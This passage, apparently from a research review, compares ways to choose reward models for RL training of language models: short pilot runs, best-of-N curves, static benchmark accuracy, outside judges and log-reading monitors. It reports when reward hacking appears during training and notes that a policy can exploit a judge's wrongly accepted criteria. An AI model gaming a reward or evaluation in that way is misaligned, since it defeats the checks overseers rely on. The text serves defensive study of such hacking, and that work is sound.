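Frick and colleagues call a full training run the gold standard for evaluating a reward model but say it is too expensive for routine use. A team could instead start the real training run with each candidate reward model and stop early.

Some differences between judges appear quickly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the panel rejected a larger share of the weak judge's newly credited criteria at the first measurement than it ever rejected of the strong judge's. A pilot of 25 to 50 steps, with a stronger judge checking the new credits, would probably have been enough to choose between the two.

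Short pilots are much less useful for ruling out hacking. A 100-step pilot would have caught only two of the six cases in CHERRL, and three of the six started after step 300. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the methods they compared hardly differed until after Sonnet's score peaked, at around step 200 or later. Huang and colleagues' verifier seemed reliable until about step 450. Lyu and colleagues estimate that a flaw becomes detectable after about 280 steps divided by its exposure, the number of wrongly rewarded responses per step, so a 100-step pilot would reveal only flaws with an exposure above 2.8.

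Best-of-N curves use the policy's own responses and require no training. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that these curves predict the quality of the trained policy, at least in mathematics and with a KL penalty. But in Wang's GSM8K study, hacking became clear in one policy only after it had moved much further from its starting point than best-of-N would at N = 1,024. Best-of-N is also unaffected by how far apart the scores are, and it predicted PPO results poorly for Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models.

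### Static accuracy as a first filter

All these methods except benchmarks built on Kim and colleagues' rules need either a training run or many samples for each candidate. The table compares the methods with ordinary accuracy.

| Method | Uses the policy's own responses | Needs a gold measure | Main cost | Checks against training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | rarely | reference labels | a few thousand scores | many studies; weak among good candidates |
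| Kim and colleagues' rules | no | reference labels | about 3,000 scores | 19 PPO runs, also used to compare designs |
| Best-of-N curve (γ) | from the starting policy | yes | over 500,000 scores | the same 19 PPO runs |
| Self-internalization gap | throughout training | no | 3,000 responses per checkpoint | six runs by its developers |
| Outside judge | throughout training | a stronger judge | 20 times the price per input token | shows late declines; no check against people |
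| Log-reading agent | throughout training | no | about $0.05 per run | six runs, all with hacking |
| Short pilot | from early training | yes | part of a run per candidate | separates some judges early; misses late hacking |

Accuracy is worth keeping because it can rule out bad candidates before a team runs other evaluations. Wen and colleagues call it "useful but limited". In Mahmoud and colleagues' screening, Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of medical criteria and wrongly accepted 37.1% of all criteria, which is enough to reject it as a judge without a pilot run.

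The same test can separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections with no extra work. GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel on medical criteria slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B (91.0% versus 90.4%), but it also wrongly accepted more criteria (7.7% versus 5.0%). Since a policy can exploit wrong acceptances, GPT-OSS-20B may be the safer choice, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy with either model.

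A filter should also have a low threshold. A threshold of 60 on RewardBench 2 would have removed the reward model that produced the best PPO policy in Malik and colleagues' study.

The choice of test prompts also matters. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models often encode one organization's policies, such as when to refuse a request, which makes general benchmarks less useful for comparing them. General benchmarks can also lead a team to overlook specialized models. On difficult English-to-Chinese translations, CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, picked the better version 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, the figures were 59% for CometKiwi and 77% for GPT-4o, so even a test limited to translation would need to match the policy's translation direction.
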